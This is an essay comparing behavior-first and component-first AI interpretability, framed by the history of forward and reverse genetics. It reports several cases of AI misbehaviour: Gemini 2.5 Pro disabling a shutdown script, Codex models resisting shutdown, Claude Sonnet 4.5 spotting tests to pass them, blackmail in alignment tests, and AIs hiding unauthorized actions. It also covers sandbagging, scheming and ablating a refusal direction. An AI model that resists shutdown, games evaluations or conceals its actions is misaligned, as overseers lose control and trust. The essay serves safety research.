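# Behavior-first and component-first AI interpretability, judged against the history of genetics

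## Terms from genetics and interpretability: starting from the behavior or from the parts

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. It is needed because developers design only the training process, which then sets the network's numerical weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers at companies and universities, explains that a developer can therefore end up with a very capable model without understanding the mechanisms behind its abilities. People who work on AI safety want to find the internal causes of harmful behavior, such as deceiving users. One approach, behavior-first interpretability, starts with something a model does and looks for what produces it inside the model. The other, component-first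 interpretability, starts with the model's parts, works out what each one does, and builds up toward behavior.

Geneticists have long had the same choice. They can start from a trait and look for the gene behind it, or start from a gene and find out which traits depend on it. Both approaches have produced decades of results, including failures, so genetics may provide evidence about what each approach tends to find and miss. Interpretability is a much younger field and does not yet have comparable evidence of its own. Using the evidence from genetics requires some terms from both fields.

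### Genes, traits and the two directions of search

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions, usually for building a protein. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and a phenotype is an observable trait of the organism. In sickle cell disease, the gene carries the instructions for one chain of hemoglobin, the protein that transports oxygen in red blood cells. The mutation replaces one amino acid in that chain with another, and the phenotype is misshapen red blood cells and anemia.

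For much of the twentieth century, geneticists could not read DNA and knew genes only by what went wrong when they changed. In an example from the biologist Sydney Brenner, a classical geneticist could not claim that a gene for tallness in plants existed until someone found dwarf mutants, because only the dwarfs proved that tallness depended on something a plant could lose through mutation.

Forward genetics grew out of this situation. *Tailoring the genome* (Nagy, Perrimon and colleagues, 2003) defines it as starting with the phenotype and working toward the affected gene. In a 1994 Web of Stories interview, *Inside-out genetics gives faster results*, Brenner described one such project, on the genes that a small worm needs to move. The geneticist collects paralyzed mutants, then crosses them in pairs to produce animals that carry both parents' mutations. If the offspring move normally, the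 two mutations are in different genes, because each parent supplied a working copy of the gene that was defective in the other. If the offspring are paralyzed, both mutations are in the same gene. If the mutants sort into ten groups, movement depends on at least ten genes. The geneticist now knows that these genes exist, but not how any of them works. Geneticists use the term "screen" for this kind of search through many mutants for those that show a chosen trait.

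Reverse genetics begins with a gene, usually one whose sequence is already available. Researchers alter the gene and observe the effect on the organism. LibreTexts' online textbook chapter *Forward and Reverse genetics* describes an example in zebrafish. Sequencing reveals a stretch of DNA that looks like a gene but has no known function. Researchers synthesize a short strand that binds to the gene's messenger RNA, the copy the cell uses to build the protein. This blocks the messenger RNA, so the cell makes little or no protein. Zebrafish embryos are transparent, so any defect in their development is easy to see. This is a knockdown, which suppresses a gene, whereas a knockout disables the gene in the DNA itself.

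The two directions differ in their starting point, whatever tools the researcher uses. Nagy and colleagues discuss a borderline case in which geneticists expose animals to a mutagen that alters genes at random, as in a forward screen, but then check the animals' DNA and keep those with a change in one particular gene. They count this as reverse genetics because the researcher had the gene in mind from the start. In 2003, they already thought new technology was blurring the border.

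### How "forward" and "reverse" got their meanings

The term "reverse genetics" came before "forward genetics". In 1978 the molecular biologist Charles Weissmann proposed the name "reversed genetics" for a new kind of experiment, in which the researcher makes a mutation at a chosen place in the genome and then studies its effect. Until then geneticists had mutated whole organisms at random and searched among the survivors. In *Directed Mutagenesis*, Shortle, DiMaio and Nathans (1981) listed "reverse genetics" as one of three names in use for the new approach, alongside "surrogate genetics" and "genetics by DNA analysis". Geneticists had been doing "forward genetics" since Mendel, but they needed a name for it only once there was another approach to contrast it with.

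During the 1980s, however, some human geneticists used "reverse genetics" for nearly the opposite procedure. They studied families with an inherited disease and looked for DNA markers that relatives inherited together with the disease. A marker is a place where the sequence varies from person to person, and one inherited with the disease showed roughly where the gene was. Researchers could then narrow the search to the gene itself, and they learned which protein it encoded only at the end. With cystic fibrosis, they had traced the disease to chromosome 7 by 1985 and isolated the gene in 1989. Holland, in *Reverse Genetics Methods*, an article for *The Scientist* from about that time, used the term for this kind of search, in which nobody knows the biochemistry of the disease beforehand. The search was probably called "reverse" because biochemistsworked from a known protein back to its gene.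 Today it would be called forward genetics, because it goes from trait to gene.

David Botstein, who had helped invent the marker method, disliked hearing it called "reverse genetics". In his *1989 Allen Award Address* (1990) he told the American Society of Human Genetics that this usage "makes no historical sense". Alfred Sturtevant, who drew the first genetic map in 1913, had located fruit fly genes by their visible effects, so this usage would make the inventor of gene mapping a reverse geneticist. Botstein allowed that Weissmann's usage counted Sturtevant's work as forward genetics, but he thought the term was confusing enough that it should be dropped. Geneticists kept it, and Weissmann's sense is now standard. The marker method is now called "positional cloning". NHGRI's *1986*, a history page of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, credits the method with its first human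 disease gene in that year, the one for chronic granulomatous disease. In medical papers from the 1980s, "reverse genetics" can have either meaning, so readers still have to check which one is intended.

Brenner had a different complaint. In the 1994 interview he accepted the method but objected to its name, saying that "it's not reverse genetics but it's inside-out". Biologists had always studied function from the outside in. With sickle cell disease they began with people who fell ill at high altitude, went on to their abnormal red cells, then to a protein that clumps in an unusual way, and after decades of work reached the one changed amino acid. Once researchers could clone and sequence genes, they could start from the inside, using the genetic code to work out the protein and then asking what a defect in the gene would do. Brenner's name never replaced the official one, which is a pity,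 because it describes the direction of the work without requiring readers to know which approach is older. It also suits neural networks, where component-first work goes from the inside out and behavior-first work from the outside in.

### What there is to find inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The smallest part that usually gets a name is the neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

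A layer of 4,000 neurons gives 4,000 activations for each word or word fragment it processes, and researchers treat this list of numbers, *h*, as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space, *v*, combines the neurons in fixed proportions, which can be positive, negative or zero. Directions matter because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues describe many of them as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several kinds of things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to try to separate them.

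A feature is a unit, often a direction, that researchers treat as standing for one concept. If activity along some direction is high whenever the text is in French and low otherwise, that direction is a candidate for a "French" feature, and its strength on a given input is the dot product *h*·*v*. The definition is loose, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal version of it. A representation is, more broadly, any pattern of activity that carries information about something, whether or not the pattern fits into one direction. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as producing a country's capital from its name.

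Researchers can test such ideas with probes, steering and ablation. To build a probe, they run thousands of sentences through the model, label each one as French or not, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model is writing, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, and see whether the output changes, for example by switching to French. In ablation, they can set a neuron's activation to zero or subtract the part of the activity that lies along *v* (for a direction of length one, *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*), and then see what the model can no longer do.

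A gentler intervention is to swap activity between two inputs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model is completing "the capital of France is" when researchers replace the activations at one place in the network with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that place carries information about which country the sentence is about. Researchers learn nothing from the swap about what the two sentences have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

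With both vocabularies in hand, the main correspondences are these:

| Genetics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Trait (phenotype), such as paralysis in a worm | Behavior, such as flattering the user |
| Gene | Component: a neuron, feature or weight |
| Knockout: disable one gene and observe the organism | Ablation: remove one component and observe the model |
| Screen: search many mutants for those that show a chosen trait | Behavioral search: run many prompts or model versions and pick out those that show a chosen behavior |

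The second row is the shakiest, since researchers do not yet agree on where one component of a network ends and the next begins.

### The same split within interpretability

Interpretability researchers made this distinction independently of genetics. Sharkey and colleagues mention "bottom-up" and "top-down" among the older ways of sorting the field, and they divide their own review of methods in a similar way.

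Reverse engineering, in the review's words, "identifies the roles of network components". Researchers break a network into components, propose a function for each, and then check the proposal. In one of the review's examples, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had concluded that certain neurons in an image-recognition network detect curves. To check this, they built simple replacements by hand and put them in place of the originals. Concept-based interpretability instead "identifies network components for given roles". Researchers propose a concept that the network might use, such as "this statement is false", and search for components that match it, typically with a probe.

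The fit with behavior-first and component-first is close but not exact, because a concept is not quite a behavior. A model may represent the fact that a sentence is in French without any visible effect on its output. Someone who starts from a behavior such as flattery will usually turn it into a concept by collecting flattering and honest answers and training a probe to tell them apart. Concept-based methods therefore suit behavior-first research, though they have other uses.

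Most circuit research so far has been behavior-first, by the rule that settles the borderline cases in genetics. Circuit researchers normally begin by choosing a task that the model can do and a set of examples of it, and only then look for the parts that matter to that task. Sharkey and colleagues classify the choice of task as a concept-based step. Circuit research is easy to mistake for component-first work because its end product is a wiring diagram.

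"Reverse engineering" a network corresponds to reverse genetics, since both start from the part. The shared word is partly a coincidence. An engineer who takes apart a finished machine works back from the product to its design, whereas Weissmann reversed the usual order of research in his field. AI researchers have also borrowed "model organism" from biology, but its meaning varies. Sharkey and colleagues use it as biologists do, for a network that many groups study in depth, like the fruit fly in genetics. Elsewhere in AI safety it usually means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

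### Three jobs for safety research

The better direction depends on what a safety team needs. Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability can help most with debugging unexpected behavior, monitoring deployed systems, and auditing for unsafe cognition. These uses roughly match three jobs of increasing difficulty.

The easiest task to describe is explaining a bad behavior that someone has already seen. Suppose users notice that a model keeps adjusting its answers to fit their opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. The developers have plenty of examples and want to find the cause, and ideally to alter it and see the behavior change.

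Detecting a known kind of bad behavior in a new case is a different problem, and it doesn't require a full explanation. The team has examples of, say, deception, and wants a detector that will flag it in conversations no human has read. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it may be hard to separate features that merely recognize deception from mechanisms that cause it, but that a crude method that flags both can still help catch a deceptive model. Such a method would presumably raise some false alarms, for example when the model is summarizing a spy novel. A harder question is whether the detector still works when a new case looks unlike the examples used to build it.

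The last job is to find a bad behavior that nobody has seen, or to rule one out. A model might underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or training might reward it for seeming safe during evaluation. In either case, the team may have no examples to label and no trait to start from. To find such a behavior, researchers need only one example, even if they understand only a small part of the network. But to rule it out by inspection, they would need some assurance that nothing relevant lies in the parts they have not examined, so Sharkey and colleagues list "enumerative safety" among the goals that might require understanding the entire model.

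## The case for starting from behaviors

Until recently, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had the long-term aim of reverse-engineering neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team dropped this aim in 2025, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explained why. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved much of its effort to safety problems in current models. Both teams still study what happens inside models, but they now more often start from a behavior that worries them. The broadest argument for this approach had come from outside both companies, some months before either announcement.

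### Models as complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made that argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe today's models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that small groups of parts lack. Scientists who study such systems rarely begin at the smallest scale. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They point out that a model often behaves much as before after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that single parts reveal less than the organization between them. That conclusion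 is a little hasty, because a network with spare copies of its important parts would also keep working after such removals.

They also doubt that a model's decisions have reasons short enough to state. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, someone could presumably have built a far smaller model instead. In a 2018 interview that they quote, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued similarly that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

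A short explanation of a model has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the edge cases, the rare situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and the risks often arise in them. An explanation of a self-driving car that covers ordinary traffic but omits a person pushing a bicycle across a highway at night would be accurate nearly all the time but of little use for safety.

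This argument also counts against their own proposal. They want researchers to find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and one such pattern is a much shorter description of a model than any circuit diagram. They would probably answer that they don't need the pattern to explain the model, because their aim is to set a safety objective and then measure and adjust the model's compliance with it. Engineers can test a detector on unusual cases without knowing how it works, but only on the cases they have thought of.

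Hendrycks and Hiscott list several component-first methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and they call the returns from more than a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". They think some exploration can continue, but that the field should spend less on component-first research and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

### Finding a direction from paired prompts

Hendrycks instead favors representation engineering, which takes its name from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others. Zou and colleagues discussed several ways to find the activity that goes with a concept. The simplest is the difference of means, which needs little more than arithmetic.

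Suppose researchers want to know how a model represents the fact that someone is testing it. They write pairs of prompts that differ in this property and in as little else as possible. One prompt in a pair might ask for a summary of an email as part of a safety evaluation, and the other might ask for the same summary for a customer. They run every prompt through the model and record the activations *h* at the same layer and the same position, often the last word fragment. Then they average the activations for the *n* test prompts, average those for the *n* ordinary prompts, and subtract:

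*m*₁ = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(test prompts)

*m*₀ = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(ordinary prompts)

*v* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Any two prompts differ in accidental ways, such as word choice. Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel these differences, leaving in *v* what differs consistently between the two groups.

Researchers read the property in a new prompt by projecting the prompt's activations *h* onto the direction *v*, which gives a score *s* = (*h*·*v*)/|*v*|, where |*v*| is the length of *v*. They steer the model by adding *αv* to the activations to strengthen the property, or subtracting *αv* to weaken it.

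A layer with only two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Pair | Test prompt | Ordinary prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (3, 6) | (1, 0) | (2, 6) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The direction is *v* = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The test prompts score between 6.2 and 6.6 and the ordinary ones between 0.6 and 2.0, so a cutoff at 3.9, halfway between the two averages, separates them. A new prompt produces the activations (6, 3). Its score is (6×3 + 3×4)/5 = 6, which is above the cutoff, so the researchers conclude that the model is treating it as a test. Subtracting *v* once changes the activations to (3, −1) but leaves activity at right angles to *v* unchanged. The score falls to (3×3 − 1×4)/5 = 1, which is typical of an ordinary prompt.

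In a real model, researchers usually choose the layer and *α* by trial. The main weakness appears even in the small example. If every test prompt were also more formal than its partner, *v* would contain formality as well as testing, and researchers couldn't tell this from the arithmetic.

Researchers have since put such directions to many uses. Hendrycks and Hiscott list making models more honest, making them harder to attack with adversarial inputs, editing their values, and removing knowledge that could serve dangerous as well as legitimate purposes. Nanda and others found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and removing it makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and their collaborators used the idea during training, for cases where every example in the training set contains a misleading cue that developers can't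 remove. They ablated the activity that corresponds to the unwanted concept while the model trained, which could stop it from learning to rely on the cue without changing the data.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues came to a similar position after years of ambitious reverse engineering, where their own results and those of others had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders failed to capture part of a model's activity, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a component, which made the results of ablation hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had started to show behaviors that safety researchers had mostly only theorized about, such as acting differently during tests. The team also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could be two to five years away, and wants its research to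 be useful by then. It would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away.

That feedback comes from a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a proxy task is to try to suppress that behavior in a current model that shows it. Nanda and colleagues ask whether success on a candidate task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The numbers improved, but the team could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mixed.

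The team also recommends "method minimalism", or starting with the easiest method that might work. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they added an instruction giving shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. They had found a cause without looking inside the model. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

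Partial understanding was enough here, and Nanda and colleagues expect that to be common. They picture a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Their successes have come from the legible part, and they are willing to ignore the tail or just limit the harm it can do. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the tail the most dangerous part of the model. The two groups agree on where to start but disagree about how much a researcher can safely leave unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have the stronger case on this point, at least for rare and severe failures.

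They disagree about component-first research too. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and say it should continue, though they think the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere. Staffing estimates give this some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. Nanda himself is gloomier about reverse engineering than "one bet among several" suggests. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda believes the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

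Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that this kind of planning steers people away from major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, and suggest exploring freely for about two weeks before looking for a task that would check the result. This is a reasonable view about how to divide up a field, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could have reached the most important discoveries by choosing tasks.

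### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its existing alignment tests, which place a model in invented situations and record whether it does something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them, so its score was poor evidence of how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

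More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to produce because most of the easy methods use text written by a language model, which the model being tested can recognize. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. They began by exploring what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. When they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness during the tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

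The best direction came from a single pair of prompts. With one pair, the difference of means is one set of activations minus the other, so accidental differences are not averaged out. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did not beat this direction. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, but they could show that the perfect score was misleading.

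The 8% is the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in those particular tests when it was less able to act on its suspicion. It is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves with real users. Nanda and colleagues regard current alignment tests as highly contrived, and the steering only partly solved the problem.

Even that reading assumes that steering revealed the misbehavior rather than caused it. The direction might have contained something besides awareness of tests. If the prompt about testing also made the model consider ethics, subtracting the direction would have weakened its attention to ethics too, and might have caused blackmail that the model would never otherwise have attempted. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it happened here. They also wonder whether the model was detecting fiction more than testing.

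The worry is harder to dismiss because several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, yet did not make it blackmail anyone. Perhaps the model still recognized the tests and only stopped talking about them. Or perhaps the direction that raised the blackmail rate did so because it also changed something other than the model's awareness of tests. A researcher who tried many directions and kept the one with the most dramatic result would tend to select for such side effects. Nanda and colleagues explain that it is safer to choose a direction by how well it suppresses awareness, without considering the misalignment rate. It would also help to steer equally hard along unrelated directions. If misalignment rose just as much, the cause would more likely be the disturbance from steering than the loss of suspicion.

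Later evidence from a different model makes hidden suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 more plausible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases of an unstated belief that it was being tested, which they corroborated with independent methods. This doesn't settle whether removing the suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 produced the 8%.

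### Why Anthropic's team changed direction

By December 2026 this kind of work had become a priority for the whole Anthropic team. Lindsey writes that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor their activations directly.

Another reason to start from behaviors is that there are now incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic then has to find the cause and explain it in public, and the cause often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its decision. This is a clear example of behavior-first research, since the incident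 comes before the search for its cause. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and the team continues to do basic research on how models think and generalize.

The two companies' teams work differently, though. Nanda and colleagues want a proxy task to guide a project, or at least to check it at the end. They say that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for the final check but not much help along the way, and that his team prefers to follow its curiosity about a behavior until it understands what is going on. Christina Lu led a project, supervised by Lindsey, whose team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to users. The team had no measurable question until it found a direction that seemed to correspond to that character. It could then ask whether holding activity along that direction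 at a high level would make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Nanda and colleagues think this looser style suits a team with good judgment and early access to new models, but doubt that it would suit most others.

Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, and the post's main example is his team's work, so the two changes of strategy do not independently confirm each other.

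### Whether a metric replaces understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues against the idea that researchers can pursue understanding and measurable results together. Its author thinks that a project meant to explain a model's behavior will in practice drift toward whatever raises the score, since the score is what shows progress. The post's example is a method that turns activations into descriptions. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model that writes the descriptions may describe thoughts that were never there. The author concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

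*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly supports Google DeepMind's change, raises a milder version of this worry by citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Nanda and colleagues accept the danger and give their own example. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep testing a method on different kinds of data and to replace a proxy task once it stops tracking the goal.

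They also reply that a proxy task can test understanding. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The second group could succeed only by learning something true about the model. Predictions can also test understanding. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should stop the model from refusing, and if Gemini resisted shutdown out of confusion, a clearer instruction should have ended the resistance. Either prediction could have been wrong. This answers the claim that pursuing a metric must come at the expense of understanding, though a team that picks a poor metric can still fail to understand the model.

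Nanda and colleagues point out that the hidden-goal experiment had its own weakness. The investigators had access to training data that included a few obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could find the goal essentially by a clever text search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since reported that AI agents given the team's descriptions can succeed on a similar task without seeing the training data. This better tests whether a method reveals what is inside a model, but someone still has to plant the flaw so that there is a known answer to check against.

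## The case for starting from components

Soon after Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. He gives two main reasons.

One argument for starting from components is that the same behavior often fits several explanations. A model that behaves well may be well-meaning, or it may be scheming, which means hiding its real aims until it can act on them. Gao compares studying behavior to debugging a program with print statements. Each run yields only a few bits of information, which may add up to a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state, and the programmer notices many wrong assumptions at once.

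Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on its alignment tests illustrates the problem, although Gao doesn't discuss it. Researchers cast doubt on the score by steering the model, but they couldn't be sure that they had removed only its suspicion of being tested. To check, they would need to know which later parts of the network use the steering direction, and for what.

Gao's other reason is that he expects future models to differ a lot from current ones. Developers who suppress a bad behavior without knowing why their method works can't tell when it will stop working. He likens this to fixing broken software by toggling settings until the problem goes away. A commenter on the post adds that using an internal warning signal to correct a model pushes training toward models that don't trigger the signal. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of noticing this and fixing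 the original fault.

Component-first researchers have also hoped to find problems before anyone sees them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls the hope, expressed in an influential 2021 paper on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), that reverse engineering might help researchers anticipate safety problems in models nobody had built yet. Behavior-first research has trouble doing this because it needs a behavior to start from.

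### Measuring whether an explanation is right

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind's team that a field needs feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. One of his two measures is feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text, and replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before.

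The other measure is circuit faithfulness. Researchers who think a circuit produces a behavior disrupt everything outside it and check whether the behavior survives. In a strict version called causal scrubbing, they also replace activity inside the circuit with activity from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct.

According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time. He sees this as room for progress. It can also weaken the incentive to use stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one. He wants the field to value rigor more.

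These tests are better than the reconstruction scores that disappointed Google DeepMind, because they require an explanation to predict what the model will do. But they still measure how well an explanation fits the model, and a team could improve that fit for years without learning anything that makes a model safer.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Gao might answer that a person needs only the details relevant to one question at a time. But the commenter points out that to be certain of even one answer, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which means examining the whole network. If Gao settles for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but not certain, the commenter sees little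 reason to call the work "ambitious". Networks also tend to compensate for disabled parts, which makes even this lower standard hard to meet.

The objection seems right about full understanding, which Gao writes "might not even be possible." But his two main reasons don't depend on full understanding. A team that knows why one safety method works can predict some of its failures without understanding the rest of the model. The commenter also likes most of the research Gao wants to do and thinks much of it is more likely than pragmatic work to carry over to very different AI systems.

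### Three features in two neurons

Researchers who start from components have to decide what the components are. Neurons were the obvious candidates, but many seemed to serve several unrelated functions. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

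*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explained this by superposition, and most of the field came to agree. A layer with two neurons can hold three features, for instance, as three arrows of length one that point 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0)

*f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

*f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their arrows add up to give the activations *h*. The network can read the strength of a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with that feature's arrow. If the arrows were at right angles, each reading would be exact. Here the dot product of any two arrows is −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. This is interference. Networks often set negative values to zero, which removes some of it:

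| Features present | Activations *h* | Readings of *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, at half strength when two occur together, and not at all when all three do. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each one appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs. If each appears independently in half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time, and the layer is nearly useless.

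Someone who studied this layer's neurons one at a time would find them confusing, because the first responds to all three features and the second responds to *f*₂ and *f*₃ in opposite ways. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, with room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair of features can interfere much less than in this example.

If networks work like this, neurons are the wrong parts to study. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described this view as the consensus.

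### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

Researchers who accept superposition have to separate the features before they can study them, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became their main tool. It takes the activations *h* at one place in the network and tries to rebuild them from a dictionary of directions *d*₁ to *dₙ*, each of length one. For each direction it computes a strength *a*, which can't be negative and should be zero on most inputs. Leaving out constant terms, the rebuilt activations are

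*ĥ* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *aₙdₙ*

The dictionary is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. The researcher chooses *λ*, and a larger value gives sparser but less accurate descriptions.

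In the two-neuron layer, a dictionary of three directions could match *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ exactly, but the true features don't always give the lowest loss. When *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and rebuilding them from the two correct directions adds a penalty of 2*λ*. An extra direction that points at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild them with a penalty of only *λ*. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore add an entry for the pair, even though the network has no such feature.

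SAEs also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted usually predicted text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would require SAEs at several layers, which could lose more information. Gao agreed with scoring SAEs this way but also wanted to judge them by whether researchers could explain when each feature is active.

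### Sparse circuits and decomposed weights

Gao's team avoids some of this difficulty by training new models that are easier to take apart. It keeps most of a model's weights at zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the circuit did not cover the model's MLP layers, which hold its neurons. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behavior of roughly similar complexity, and a researcher can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

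The team also used a somewhat stricter test. To check a circuit, researchers often replace the activity of everything outside it with an average. If they average over examples of the task, the average still contains whatever those examples share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Gao's team averaged over the model's general training text, which removes that shared information. The test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. Gao also concedes that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the selected circuits.

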